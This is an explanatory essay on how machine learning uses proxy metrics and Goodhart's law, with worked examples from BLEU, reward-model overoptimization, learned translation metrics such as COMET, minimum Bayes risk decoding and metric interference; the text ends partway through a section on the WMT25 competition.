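# What machine learning gained and lost by optimizing weak proxy metrics

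## What a proxy metric is and what it means to optimize one

In machine learning, developers write a procedure that adjusts a program to data, instead of writing the program's rules by hand. That procedure needs a number to raise or lower. For some tasks, the number is nearly the same as the goal. A chess program should win, for example, and wins are easy to count. For many other tasks, developers want something they cannot compute, such as a translation that reads well and keeps the meaning, or a news feed worth someone's time. They then choose a score they can compute and hope that it rises and falls with what they want.

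The *intended quality* is what the designers or users want from a system, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *proxy metric* is a computable score that they use in its place. For example, suppose a school wants its pupils to understand history. An experienced teacher can usually tell whether a pupil does by talking with her for fifteen minutes, and a second teacher will often agree. Understanding history is an *underspecified goal*, meaning that people grasp it well enough to judge examples but not well enough to write a formula for it. So the school sets an exam and uses the mark as a proxy metric. The mark is useful because a pupil who understands nothing will seldom do well, but it also depends on which topics came up and how much the pupil has practised sitting exams.

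Translation is a similar case. A bilingual reader can usually pick the better of two translations of a sentence, but nobody has managed to turn that ability into a rule. Researchers have scored machine translations by formula anyway. The most famous formula, BLEU, counts the short runs of words that a machine's output shares with a human translation, so a good translation that uses different words can score badly.

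Besides the lack of a formula, another reason to use a proxy is that the true objective can take too long to measure. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of "How factually accurate is this claim?", a question that people can answer only by careful checking, which is too slow to repeat for every output of a system in training. The company therefore trains a second model to predict people's preferences and uses its predictions as the score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had already used people's choices between pairs of short stretches of behaviour to train simulated robots and Atari-playing systems without access to any reward function. About an hour of human time was enough to teach some new behaviours. A person's choices are only evidence of what that person wants, so even a score based directly on those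 choices can differ from the true objective. This fits the advice in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) that a reward function should often be treated as a proxy for the true objective, not as its definition.

### Three levels of optimization pressure

How much a proxy's flaws matter depends on how strongly people select or train a system to raise its score. This strength is called *optimization pressure*, and it varies widely between uses of the same score.

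At its lightest, people use the score to compare finished systems. Two teams build translation systems by whatever methods they like, and a third party scores both on the same texts. Neither team shaped its system around the score, so whatever relation held between score and quality among earlier systems probably still holds for these two. (Over the years even this adds up. If a field publishes and builds on only the methods that score higher, it is selecting on the score, slowly.)

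Tuning a system optimizes the metric more strongly. Developers can try hundreds of combinations of settings, such as the length of the outputs or the relative weight of two components, and keep whichever scores highest. Some combinations will score well for reasons unrelated to quality, and the more combinations the developers try, the more likely they are to pick one of these.

Optimization is strongest when developers use the score directly to select outputs or train the model. Selection usually means *best-of-n*, where the system produces n outputs for the same request, a program scores them, and the user receives only the top one. This leaves the model unchanged, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes it as a search very close to the starting model. In *reinforcement learning*, a program scores the model's outputs, and the training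 algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The process repeats with the updated model, often many thousands of times, so the changes accumulate.

Researchers often measure this third kind of pressure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of a model's outputs has moved from where it began. For best-of-n, the usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, in units called nats. Picking the best of 1,000 outputs gives about 5.9 nats, and each further doubling of n adds only about 0.7. In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI could typically reach around 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 outputs per request to reach the same divergence.

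KL divergence is a rough measure of optimization. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the gap between the usual formula for best-of-n and the exact divergence has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, both when it improves a system and when it makes it worse, so ten nats under one method are not equivalent to ten nats under the other.

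### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The standard warning about optimizing a proxy comes from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, an economist who was Chief Adviser to the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern usually breaks down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". McIntyre (2000) cites a popular encyclopaedia's explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset. If a government targets one measure of money, the money may move into assets that the measure does not cover.

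The best-known wording of *Goodhart's law* is later and much broader. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", following a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin on the history of accountability. In this general sense, Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once someone makes it a target. This is an excellent slogan but a vague prediction, because it doesn't specify how much value the measure loses, how soon, or through what mechanism.

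Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated four routes. In terms of the school exam:

- *Regressional*: the mark is inexact, so choosing the pupils with the highest marks means choosing for luck as well as for understanding.
- *Extremal*: marks tracked understanding among ordinary pupils, and selection for extreme marks reaches cases in which the old relation no longer holds.
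- *Causal*: someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between mark and understanding, as when a teacher drills exam technique or simply alters the grades.
- *Adversarial*: another party with aims of its own exploits the metric, as in the (possibly invented) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

These categories often occur together, and Manheim and Garrabrant warn that they do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. The banks that invent new assets look most like the adversarial case, but much of the trouble in machine learning arises without an opponent.

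### The best of 1,000 candidates

The regressional variant is the only one of the four that no choice of metric can avoid, and it is simple to calculate. Suppose that the quality of 1,000 candidates, such as translations of one sentence, follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). Each candidate's proxy score equals its quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. Suppose also that score and quality have a correlation of 0.5. This is a fairly poor metric, since the error has three times the variance of the quality.

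The next step is to keep the candidate with the highest score. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution: (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. At n = 1,000 this is 3.24, so we can expect the highest score to be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average.

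When score and quality are jointly normal, a candidate whose score is m standard deviations above average has an expected quality of m times the correlation between the two, also in standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.5, a score of 3.24 therefore gives an expected quality of 1.62. *Sampling with Costs* (Skufca and ben-Avraham, 2015) derived the general result with a hiring committee in mind. It showed that the gain under measurement error is the gain a perfect judge would obtain, multiplied by the correlation between measured and true worth. This factor does not depend on n.

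| Candidates | Expected top score | Expected quality of that candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 |

*Both columns count standard deviations above the average, at a correlation of 0.5.*

So the proxy halves the gain, but a candidate 1.62 standard deviations above average is still better than about 95 in every 100. Using the score was therefore right, even though anyone who took it at face value would have expected a candidate better than 999 in 1,000.

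A perfect judge could reach the same expected quality by looking at just twelve candidates, so the weak metric wastes most of the search through a thousand. About one time in thirty, the top-scoring candidate is worse than the average candidate, and it is rarely the best of the thousand. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* describes how, as the number of candidates n grows, the chance that one candidate ranks first on both the metric and true quality falls towards 1/n, even though the average quality of the top scorer keeps rising. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The tallest player available is unlikely to be the best, but a team of tall players will beat a team drawn at random.

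This loss is fairly easy to allow for, because anyone who knows the correlation can discount the score in advance. It also cannot produce *overoptimization*, which means raising a proxy past the point where the intended quality stops improving or falls. Gao and colleagues point out that in the normal model, quality must always rise with the proxy. In their own experiments it rose and then fell, so either the errors did not follow the model's assumptions or one of the other variants contributed. They attribute the result mostly to the extremal variant.

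The calculation relies on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large errors very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error has a thick enough tail, so that large errors are more common, score and quality become negatively correlated among the top scorers. The second assumption is that the correlation of 0.5, which was measured on ordinary candidates, still holds three standard deviations out, where there were no candidates to check. A training procedure that keeps changing the model can go much further out than that.

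### *The Bitter Lesson*

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes a well-known case for pushing hard on a score anyway, though not in those terms. It looks back over 70 years of artificial intelligence research and concludes that general methods that make use of more computation have worked best, "and by a large margin". Researchers kept trying to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped for a while and felt satisfying, but then progress stalled. As computation got cheaper, search and learning overtook these programs because they were simple methods that could make use of more of it. In chess, a program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Some twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge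 of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

Each of these fields had a score to improve, though Sutton does not discuss metrics. In chess and Go, the score was winning, which is a player's only goal. In speech recognition, one can count the words a system gets wrong, and in vision, the pictures it mislabels. At first sight, both counts are close to what people wanted. Search and learning need a score of this kind because extra computation can find better answers only if some procedure can distinguish better answers from worse ones, millions of times and without human involvement.

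For other goals, nobody has a faithful score. A developer can apply the same general methods to a rough proxy, and they will raise it just as efficiently. More computation then puts more optimization pressure on an approximation. If the errors behave like those in the example above, the intended quality still improves, though more slowly than the score. If they do not, the quality may stall or get worse while the score keeps rising, and a developer cannot tell from the score alone which is happening.

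## Machine translation and the BLEU score

A team building a translation system tries many small changes and needs to know whether each one improved the translations. For a long time, the only reliable way to find out was to have people read them. *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* (Doddington, 2002) reports that this was so slow and expensive that evaluation could do little to guide translation research. In July 2001, IBM described a cheap substitute at a research meeting in Philadelphia and called it an "evaluation understudy". Kishore Papineni and three colleagues published the method the next year as BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy".

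BLEU is a *reference-based metric*, meaning it scores a system's output by comparing it with one or more human-written texts. Its inventors intended it only to help developers "weed out bad ideas from good ideas" during development, while people would still make the important judgments. Within a few years, researchers were also using it to compare rival systems, support claims in papers and set the systems' parameters.

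### The formula

BLEU counts *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words, treating punctuation marks as words. For each length from one to four, it counts the n-grams in the machine's output that also occur in a human reference, then divides by the total number of n-grams of that length in the output. This gives four precisions, p₁ to p₄. Single words mostly show whether the output has the right vocabulary, and longer runs show whether the words are in a plausible order.

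The program limits ("clips") the credit for a repeated n-gram to the highest number of times it appears in any one reference. Without this rule, an output consisting of "the" seven times would have perfect single-word precision against almost any English reference.

Precision also has a blind spot, because it measures how much of the output is in the references and ignores whatever the output leaves out. A system could score well by translating only the easy words. BLEU therefore includes a *brevity penalty*, BP, which depends on the length of the output, c, and the length of the closest references, r:

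BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

An 18-word output scored against a 20-word reference would lose about a tenth of its score. The rest of the formula is the geometric mean of the four precisions, so if any of them is zero, the whole score is zero. This happens often with single sentences, which is one reason BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set. Scores run from 0 to 1, though most papers multiply them by 100.

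Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, give an example from a news report about a prisoner being flown to the United States. One of four human translators wrote that he "appeared calm as he was led to the American plane". The machine translation was "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane ..." It has 18 words, counting punctuation.

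| Length of run | Runs in the output | Runs also in a reference | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18 | 15 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 17 | 10 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 16 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 | 0.20 |

The three single words that earn no credit are "when", "taken" and the second comma, which doesn't count because no reference has more than one. The four precisions multiply to 0.031, and the fourth root of that is 0.42. The closest reference is also 18 words long, so there is no brevity penalty and 0.42 is the final score.

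### 40,320 sentences with the same score

Of the 17 pairs of neighbouring words in the machine's sentence, ten occur in a reference. Splitting the sentence between the words of each of the other seven pairs gives eight pieces, such as "he was" and "to the American plane". Every matching run of two, three or four words lies inside one piece, so the pieces can be arranged in any of 8! = 40,320 orders without losing a match.

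One of them, "Taken to Miami, Florida. he was when which will, to the American plane appeared calm", also has a BLEU score of 0.42. The words "when" and "taken" did not contribute to the score, so replacing them with "black" and "helicopters" would not lower it.

In general, a sentence of k words with b matching pairs has at least (k − b)! such orderings. For one of the best systems of 2005, some sentences had more than 10⁷³. The number shrinks as a translation gets closer to a reference, so the problem is worst for poor translations. Callison-Burch and colleagues conclude that a higher BLEU score does not guarantee a better translation, because many sentences of different quality share each score.

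This is a theoretical point, as they acknowledge. Real translation systems don't shuffle their sentences at random, and a metric can safely miss faults that never occur. The more practical question is whether BLEU still worked once developers used it to choose their systems.

### Tuning on BLEU

The main translation systems of the 2000s were *phrase-based*. They split a sentence into short phrases, looked up possible translations of each phrase in a table learned from existing translations, and searched for the best combination. To rank the combinations, a system computed a weighted sum of a dozen or so numbers, such as how often each phrase translation had occurred and how natural the result was as English. Developers had to set the weights.

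*Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) introduced what became the standard method, which sets the weights to maximize the score on a chosen metric, usually BLEU. *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization* (Cer, Manning and Jurafsky, 2010) describes how it works. The system translates a set of tuning sentences and keeps a list of candidate translations for each. BLEU depends only on the top candidate in each list, so a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect on it, and methods that rely on a slope don't work. Och's method moves the weights along a straight line. Each candidate's weighted total changes linearly along that line, so the top candidate can change only where two totals cross. The program computes BLEU for each stretch between crossings and picks the stretch with the best score. It then tries other directions,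 translates the sentences again with the new weights, and repeats the process.

This puts only moderate optimization pressure on BLEU, because there are few weights to adjust (14 for Chinese and 16 for Arabic in the experiments by Cer and colleagues) and every candidate still comes from the same phrase table. A tuning program with so little freedom is unlikely to produce the black helicopters.

### The 2005 NIST evaluation

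The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a yearly evaluation that scored translation systems by BLEU and by human judgement. Two judges rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for *fluency* and for *adequacy*, which is how much of the reference translation's meaning it conveyed. In the Arabic-to-English part of the 2005 evaluation, the entry that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU.

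Callison-Burch and colleagues compared this entry with the one BLEU ranked second, on a sentence about an Iranian minister boycotting a conference. The entry people preferred said that he "will not attend" and accused Iran of "interfering", where the reference had "would boycott" and "meddling". BLEU gives no credit for synonyms that none of the references use. The second-ranked entry had roughly as many matching n-grams but did not convey that he was staying away.

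Across the seven entries, the squared correlation (R²) between BLEU and human adequacy scores was 0.14, so BLEU accounted for about a seventh of the variation in those scores. Without the odd entry, R² was 0.87. For fluency, R² was 0.002 with the odd entry and 0.74 without it.

The odd entry was not a purely automatic system, however. English speakers who knew no Arabic had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and then edited the result. The other six were all phrase-based systems trained on the same parallel texts, and most of them used BLEU to set their weights. So this case says little about how BLEU ranks one machine against another of the same type, where it did rather well. (With only seven points, one outlier can also do a lot of damage to a correlation.)

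To check whether human help was the whole explanation, Callison-Burch and colleagues ran a second test, from French to English. They took Systran, a commercial system built on hand-written rules, and trained a phrase-based system on so little data that its BLEU score was only slightly above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system and found Systran much better than one would expect from its BLEU score. The phrase-based system had learned from the same collection of parliamentary proceedings that supplied the test sentences. This probably helped it match the references' wording, which raises BLEU but makes little difference to a reader.

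"Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research" (2006) recommended using BLEU to track changes to a single system, compare systems of similar design and tune parameters, but not to compare systems that work in very different ways. It also noted that some researchers had tried adding grammar or word-sense disambiguation to their systems and reported failure because BLEU did not improve. Some of those ideas may have improved the translations in ways that BLEU did not measure.

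### Rival metrics as targets

Tuning on a metric less crude than BLEU ought to give better translations, and by 2010 there were several candidates. METEOR gives credit for synonyms and for words that share a stem. TER (translation edit rate) counts the edits needed to turn the output into a reference, and TERp refines TER by also allowing paraphrases. All of these tended to correlate better with human judgments than BLEU did.

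Cer and colleagues tuned otherwise identical phrase-based systems, each on a different metric, then asked people which of two translations was easier to read and closer in meaning to the reference. They used 200 Chinese and 200 Arabic sentences, with three judgements on each pair of translations. For Chinese, people preferred the system tuned on standard BLEU to the one tuned on TERp in 57.5% of cases. For Arabic, they preferred it to the one tuned on a version of METEOR in 62%. Both preferences were statistically significant. Standard BLEU won nine of its thirteen reported comparisons, and none of its four losses was statistically significant.

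The losses include both comparisons with NIST's metric, a variant of BLEU that gives more weight to informative n-grams. In most pairs, the translations were about equally good whichever metric was used to tune the system.

A metric that is better at ranking existing systems can be a worse target for tuning, because its agreement with human judges was measured before anyone tuned on it. METEOR's usual settings, for example, put most of the weight on covering the reference's words, which favours long outputs. Systems tuned on TERp also varied a lot from one run to the next. Cer and colleagues note that BLEU would fail badly without its brevity penalty, because tuning would probably produce absurdly short translations. With the penalty, BLEU had no weakness that was as easy to exploit by tuning a dozen weights.

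The study supports BLEU only against the alternatives available in 2010, on phrase-based systems and with fairly small samples. But most of the field was using BLEU this way at the time, and nobody had a clearly better option for that use.

### Google's neural system

In 2016, Google tested a much stronger form of optimization. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes the neural network that was to replace Google's phrase-based translator. Such a network produces a translation one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Ordinary training raises the probability it assigns to the human translation, without using BLEU.

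The team then added a second training stage, which used reinforcement learning to adjust the whole network to raise a score close to BLEU. Since BLEU works badly on single sentences, they used a substitute called GLEU. It counts all runs of one to four words and takes the smaller of two shares, the share of the output's runs that are in the reference and the share of the reference's runs that are in the output. For each sentence, the training program sampled 15 translations and made those that scored above average more probable. It also kept a little of the original training objective for stability. For English to French, this stage took about three days.

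The team compared the results on 500 sentences with the best phrase-based translations and the human references. Raters fluent in both languages scored each translation from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| English to French | BLEU | Human score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system, before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
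| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

*Each neural entry combines eight separately trained networks.*

Switching from phrase-based to neural translation raised BLEU by 3.35 points and the human raters' score by 0.59, which closed more than half of the gap to human translators. Training on BLEU then added another 0.81 BLEU points but did not change the human raters' score.

Wu and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The sample of 500 sentences was fairly small, the gain in BLEU may have been too small for raters to notice, and BLEU may not match translation quality as people perceive it. A rough calculation helps to weigh the first two. The earlier change raised the human score by about 0.18 points per point of BLEU, so at the same rate, a gain of 0.81 BLEU should have raised it by about 0.14. If the ratings of the two versions of a sentence typically differed by about one point, the average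 difference over 500 sentences would be uncertain by about 0.04, and a gain of 0.14 should have been visible. If they typically differed by two points, noise could easily have hidden the gain. The experiment is therefore some evidence that the last 0.81 points of BLEU improved human scores less than the earlier ones did, but only weak evidence that they brought no improvement. It doesn't show overoptimization, since a fall from 4.46 to 4.44 is too small to be meaningful.

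The gains in BLEU were not entirely reliable either. Reinforcement learning raised the score of single networks translating from English to French from 38.95 to 39.92. For English to German, it added about 0.4 points on the development data, but the test score fell from 24.67 to 24.60.

Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data, because the team doubted that it improved anything except BLEU. Raters compared the simpler system with the phrase-based translator that Google was then using, in six language directions. It closed between 58% and 87% of the gap between that translator and human translations. (This is the meaning of the paper's well-known claim that the new system reduced errors by about 60%.)

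BLEU still contributed to this success. The team used it to compare ways of splitting words into pieces and to tune the search for the best translation, where adjusting two settings raised the score from 30.3 to 31.4 on development data. Most of the improvement presumably came from the neural network and the amount of data, but BLEU seems to have been a useful guide to the developers' choices. It stopped being useful, or nearly so, when the network was trained to maximize it.

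### Better translations, lower scores

In Google's experiment, raising the BLEU score did not improve translation quality. Four years later, other researchers at the company found a case in which BLEU ranked two systems in the opposite order from human judges. In *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020) suspected that the references were part of the cause. Human translators often stay close to the word order and phrasing of the original, which produces a recognizable style called *translationese*. A system that translates literally will match such references more often than one that writes natural German.

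They therefore had linguists rewrite the references, changing the wording as much as possible while keeping the meaning. Then they built two English-to-German systems from the same components, following the design of the winning entry in WMT 2019, the field's annual competition. They used BLEU to choose the design and weights of both systems, with the standard references for one and the paraphrased references for the other.

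| | Tuned on standard references | Tuned on paraphrased references |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU, standard references | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| BLEU, paraphrased references | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| Human quality score (0–6) | 4.27 | 4.72 |
| Preferred for fluency | 27.2% | 63.8% |

The system that professional linguists preferred scored 5.2 points lower on standard BLEU. A team that chose between systems by their BLEU scores, as was usual, would have rejected it.

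For "Tomorrow's a different beast", the system tuned on standard references gave the word-for-word "Morgen ist ein anderes Biest", which means little in German. The other system gave "Morgen ist alles anders" ("tomorrow everything is different"). Much of the first system's lead in BLEU came from stock phrases such as "Er sagte, dass" ("he said that"), which are easy to match when the German follows the structure of the English. Freer translation can also go wrong, and in at least one sentence the literal version was the correct one.

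Combining the predictions of four networks raised standard BLEU by 2.5 points on the test sentences but lowered the paraphrased score by 0.3, so Freitag and colleagues kept this step in the first system and dropped it from the second. They suspect that the combination favours common, average wording that all four networks agree on.

A system tuned on standard BLEU should score well on standard BLEU, but the size of its lead is surprising, and so is readers' preference for the other system. The human comparison didn't include an untuned system, so it doesn't show whether tuning on standard references made translations worse than before. It does show that a better target was available at the time, one that required paraphrasing only 1,500 reference sentences.

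### How well BLEU agrees with people

Individual cases like these can mislead, because researchers are more likely to write about a surprising failure than a metric that worked as expected. Early evidence for BLEU was fairly good. The survey page *Correlation of Automatic and Manual Metrics* reports that Coughlin (2003) found support for it in 124 evaluations covering many European language pairs.

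*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) is the broadest check of the metric. It borrows its method from medicine, where doctors often judge a drug by a substitute outcome, such as the amount of virus in the blood, but first need evidence that the substitute predicts how patients fare. Reiter systematically searched the field's main archive and found 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluation in 34 papers. Following a German medical institute, he counted correlations of 0.85 and above as high and those from 0.70 to 0.85 as medium.

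Most of the correlations between BLEU scores and human evaluations were medium or high for whole translation systems. They were poor for single translated texts and for programs that generate text without translating.

BLEU may be more reliable for comparing systems than for judging single texts because it has two kinds of error. Some errors are close to random, as when the reference uses one synonym and the output another, and these mostly cancel out over thousands of sentences. Others are systematic, such as a bias toward literal wording, and averaging does not remove them. If two systems are equally literal, the systematic error is about the same for both and the comparison is still fair. This would explain why BLEU did well on six similar systems in 2005 and badly on Systran. It would also explain the result of Freitag and colleagues, whose two systems shared their components but differed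 in how literally they translated.

BLEU's agreement with human judgments was unstable even for whole systems. Reiter collected results from ten years of WMT competitions, all for news translation between German and English. From German to English, the correlation ranged from 0.12 in 2008 to 0.90 in 2013. In the other direction, it ranged from −0.43 in 2009 to 0.83 in 2013. Some of this variation is probably noise, and the organizers switched to a different type of correlation in 2014. Still, a developer in 2009 could not have known that BLEU would tend to rank better English-to-German systems lower that year.

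The human evaluations in these studies were also proxies. Nearly all asked people for ratings or rankings in an artificial setting, and none measured how real users fared with a translation. Reiter concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU for its original purpose, quick checks during development, but that a paper should not rely mainly on BLEU to show that a method works.

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) examined 769 machine translation papers published between 2010 and 2020 and found that a growing share drew their conclusions from differences in BLEU alone, with neither human evaluation nor a test of statistical significance. Neural networks replaced phrase-based systems during that decade, so for several years researchers were comparing different kinds of systems, which Callison-Burch and colleagues had warned against doing with BLEU in 2006.

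### BLEU in 2025 and 2026

*12 Critical Flaws of BLEU*, an essay that argues for retiring the metric, cites 37 critical papers published between 2003 and 2022. It also points out that developers went on to use BLEU for large language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM.

BLEU remains in use in the mid-2020s, though careful researchers now tend to report it beside a learned metric such as COMET, which predicts human ratings. BLEU has lasted because it takes very little computation, needs no trained model, and gives the same score every time, and because researchers can compare their results with more than twenty years of published scores. It is still a reasonable way for a developer to check whether changing one setting broke something. It is a poor way to decide whether a general-purpose language model translates better than a specialized system, because their wording may differ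 in ways that affect BLEU scores but not translation quality.

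## Translation metrics learned from human ratings

WMT collects human ratings of machine translations for its yearly competition, and by 2020 it had many years' worth. Researchers trained neural networks on these ratings to predict how people would rate a new translation, which had not been possible when IBM designed BLEU. A score of this kind is a *learned metric*. It is still a proxy metric, but its developers do not have to write down what makes a translation good, as long as they have enough examples of people's judgements.

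### COMET, BLEURT and MetricX

The three best-known learned metrics all start from a language model that has learned from large amounts of text to represent sentences with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers. The developers then train the model on translations that people have rated, adjusting its parameters to shrink the difference between its predicted ratings and the human ones.

BLEURT, which Google introduced in 2020, compares a translation with a reference, as BLEU does. COMET, released the same year by the translation company Unbabel, uses the source sentence as well as the reference, which helps when the reference is loose or wrong. MetricX, a later metric from Google, predicts a penalty for errors, so lower scores are better. Some versions of these metrics, such as CometKiwi, need no reference. Researchers call this *quality estimation*, and it is useful because nobody has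 a reference for a sentence that a user has just typed.

Learned metrics replaced BLEU in much of the field because they agreed better with human judges. Unlike BLEU, they can give credit to a translation that has a similar meaning to the reference but uses different words. The 2022 report on WMT's yearly comparison of metrics was subtitled "Stop Using BLEU".

A learned metric's faults, however, are hard to predict. You can tell from BLEU's formula that it won't penalize some reorderings of words, but COMET has hundreds of millions of parameters, so the only way to find out what it misses is to test it.

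### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

A better metric is also a more tempting target. The most common way to optimize one in translation is *minimum Bayes risk* (MBR) decoding, a form of best-of-n selection with the metric as the score. The difficulty is that COMET and BLEURT need a reference, and a system in use has none. MBR gets around this by using the system's other outputs as stand-in references:

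1. The system draws n different translations of the same sentence.
2. A program scores each translation with the metric, treating each of the others in turn as the reference.
3. It averages these scores and returns the translation with the highest average.

Suppose a system draws three translations of the French sentence "Il a raté son train", in which *raté* means "missed" but can mean "failed" in other contexts. With invented scores, the calculation might look like this:

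| Candidate | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. He missed his train | – | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 2. He missed the train | 0.9 | – | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 3. He failed his train | 0.6 | 0.5 | – | 0.55 |

MBR selects the first candidate. The method works when good translations resemble one another and bad ones contain different errors. If two of the three candidates had used "failed", MBR would probably have kept the mistake.

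Human judges generally rate translations chosen with quality metrics above those from ordinary decoding. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) cites four studies with this result. In one of them, published in 2022, Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google used MBR with BLEURT and found that human ratings improved while BLEU fell.

Shu, Yoo and Ha went further in 2021 and trained a translation model with BLEURT as the reward. Human judges found the translations more accurate and more complete. When Google trained on something close to BLEU in 2016, the human score did not change, so replacing the metric seems to have made this kind of training worthwhile. However, Pombal and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yan and colleagues in which models optimized for BLEURT could produce absurd translations that still scored highly.

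### Metric interference

Once developers have used a metric to build a system, they can no longer trust it to evaluate that system. Pombal and colleagues call this problem *metric interference*. To measure it, they took a translation model with 7 billion parameters, drew 20 candidates per sentence, and ran MBR with several metrics. The baseline was greedy decoding, which simply takes the most probable next piece of text at each step. These are the results for English to Chinese:

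| Metric used to choose | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (greedy) | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
| BLEU | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 1.43 |
| COMET | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |

Choosing by COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points and lowered BLEU by 4.25. Between two systems built without COMET, a lead of that size would mean that people preferred the winner more than nine times in ten. Here it is hard to know what it means. The drop in BLEU is not much of a warning, since BLEU also fell in studies where people thought the translations had improved. BLEURT got slightly worse and MetricX got better. (Choosing by BLEU did not even raise BLEU, presumably because word overlap with other machine outputs says little about overlap with a human translation.)

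The distortion is easier to see in individual sentences. Pombal and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter version, an improvement made without using any metric. COMET and chrF, a metric that counts matching runs of characters, ranked the two translations the same way for more than 70% of sentences. When the improvement came from choosing translations by COMET score, the two metrics agreed on about 63% of sentences and disagreed on about 33%, and the extra disagreements were in COMET's favour. The same distortion appeared between COMET and human scores on WMT24 data.

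Researchers have usually dealt with this by optimizing one metric and evaluating with another. That would work if the two metrics' errors were unrelated. But most learned metrics start from similar language models and train on similar ratings, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

If COMET and BLEURT share errors, choosing translations by COMET can also inflate their BLEURT scores. As a simple model, suppose that a COMET score is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts with equal variance: the translation's true quality, an error that COMET shares with BLEURT, and an error of its own. BLEURT has the same structure, with the same shared error. Choosing by COMET then raises all three of its parts equally on average, so a 3-point gain in COMET consists of 1 point of quality, 1 of shared error and 1 of COMET's own error. BLEURT rises by 2 points, twice the real gain, because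 it includes the shared error. The two metrics would have a correlation of 0.67 in this model, not far from the 0.75 that Pombal and colleagues measured between them on individual translations.

Language models used as judges have the same problem. In the Chinese-to-English test, choosing translations with a judge called Prometheus raised the Prometheus score from 3.54 to 4.06 (out of 5) but lowered the COMET score from 81.58 to 80.78.

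The interference was milder when a metric only selected the training data. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 sentence pairs, chosen from a pool of 10 million either at random or by a metric. On each metric, the highest-scoring model was the one trained on data selected by that metric or a closely related one. Still, selection by CometKiwi improved all nine scores over random selection, including BLEU, which rose from 21.70 to 26.16. The BLEU gain is good evidence that the translations really improved, because BLEU is unlikely to share many of CometKiwi's errors.

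Pombal and colleagues also propose replacing the inflated score with a predicted one. They train a program on systems without interference to predict the compromised metric from many other metrics. On WMT24 data, this method ranked systems more accurately than the leading metrics did for most language pairs, but it will not remove an error that all the metrics share.

### The WMT25 competition

A year later, one system came first on almost every automatic ranking in WMT's competition, but human evaluators then disagreed with those rankings. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes 60 systems. That was too many for people to rate in every language, so the organizers used automatic scores to pick about 18 systems per language pair for people to rate. For most pairs, they averaged five scores, from MetricX, CometKiwi, XCOMET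 (a relative of COMET that also marks errors) and two general language models used as judges.

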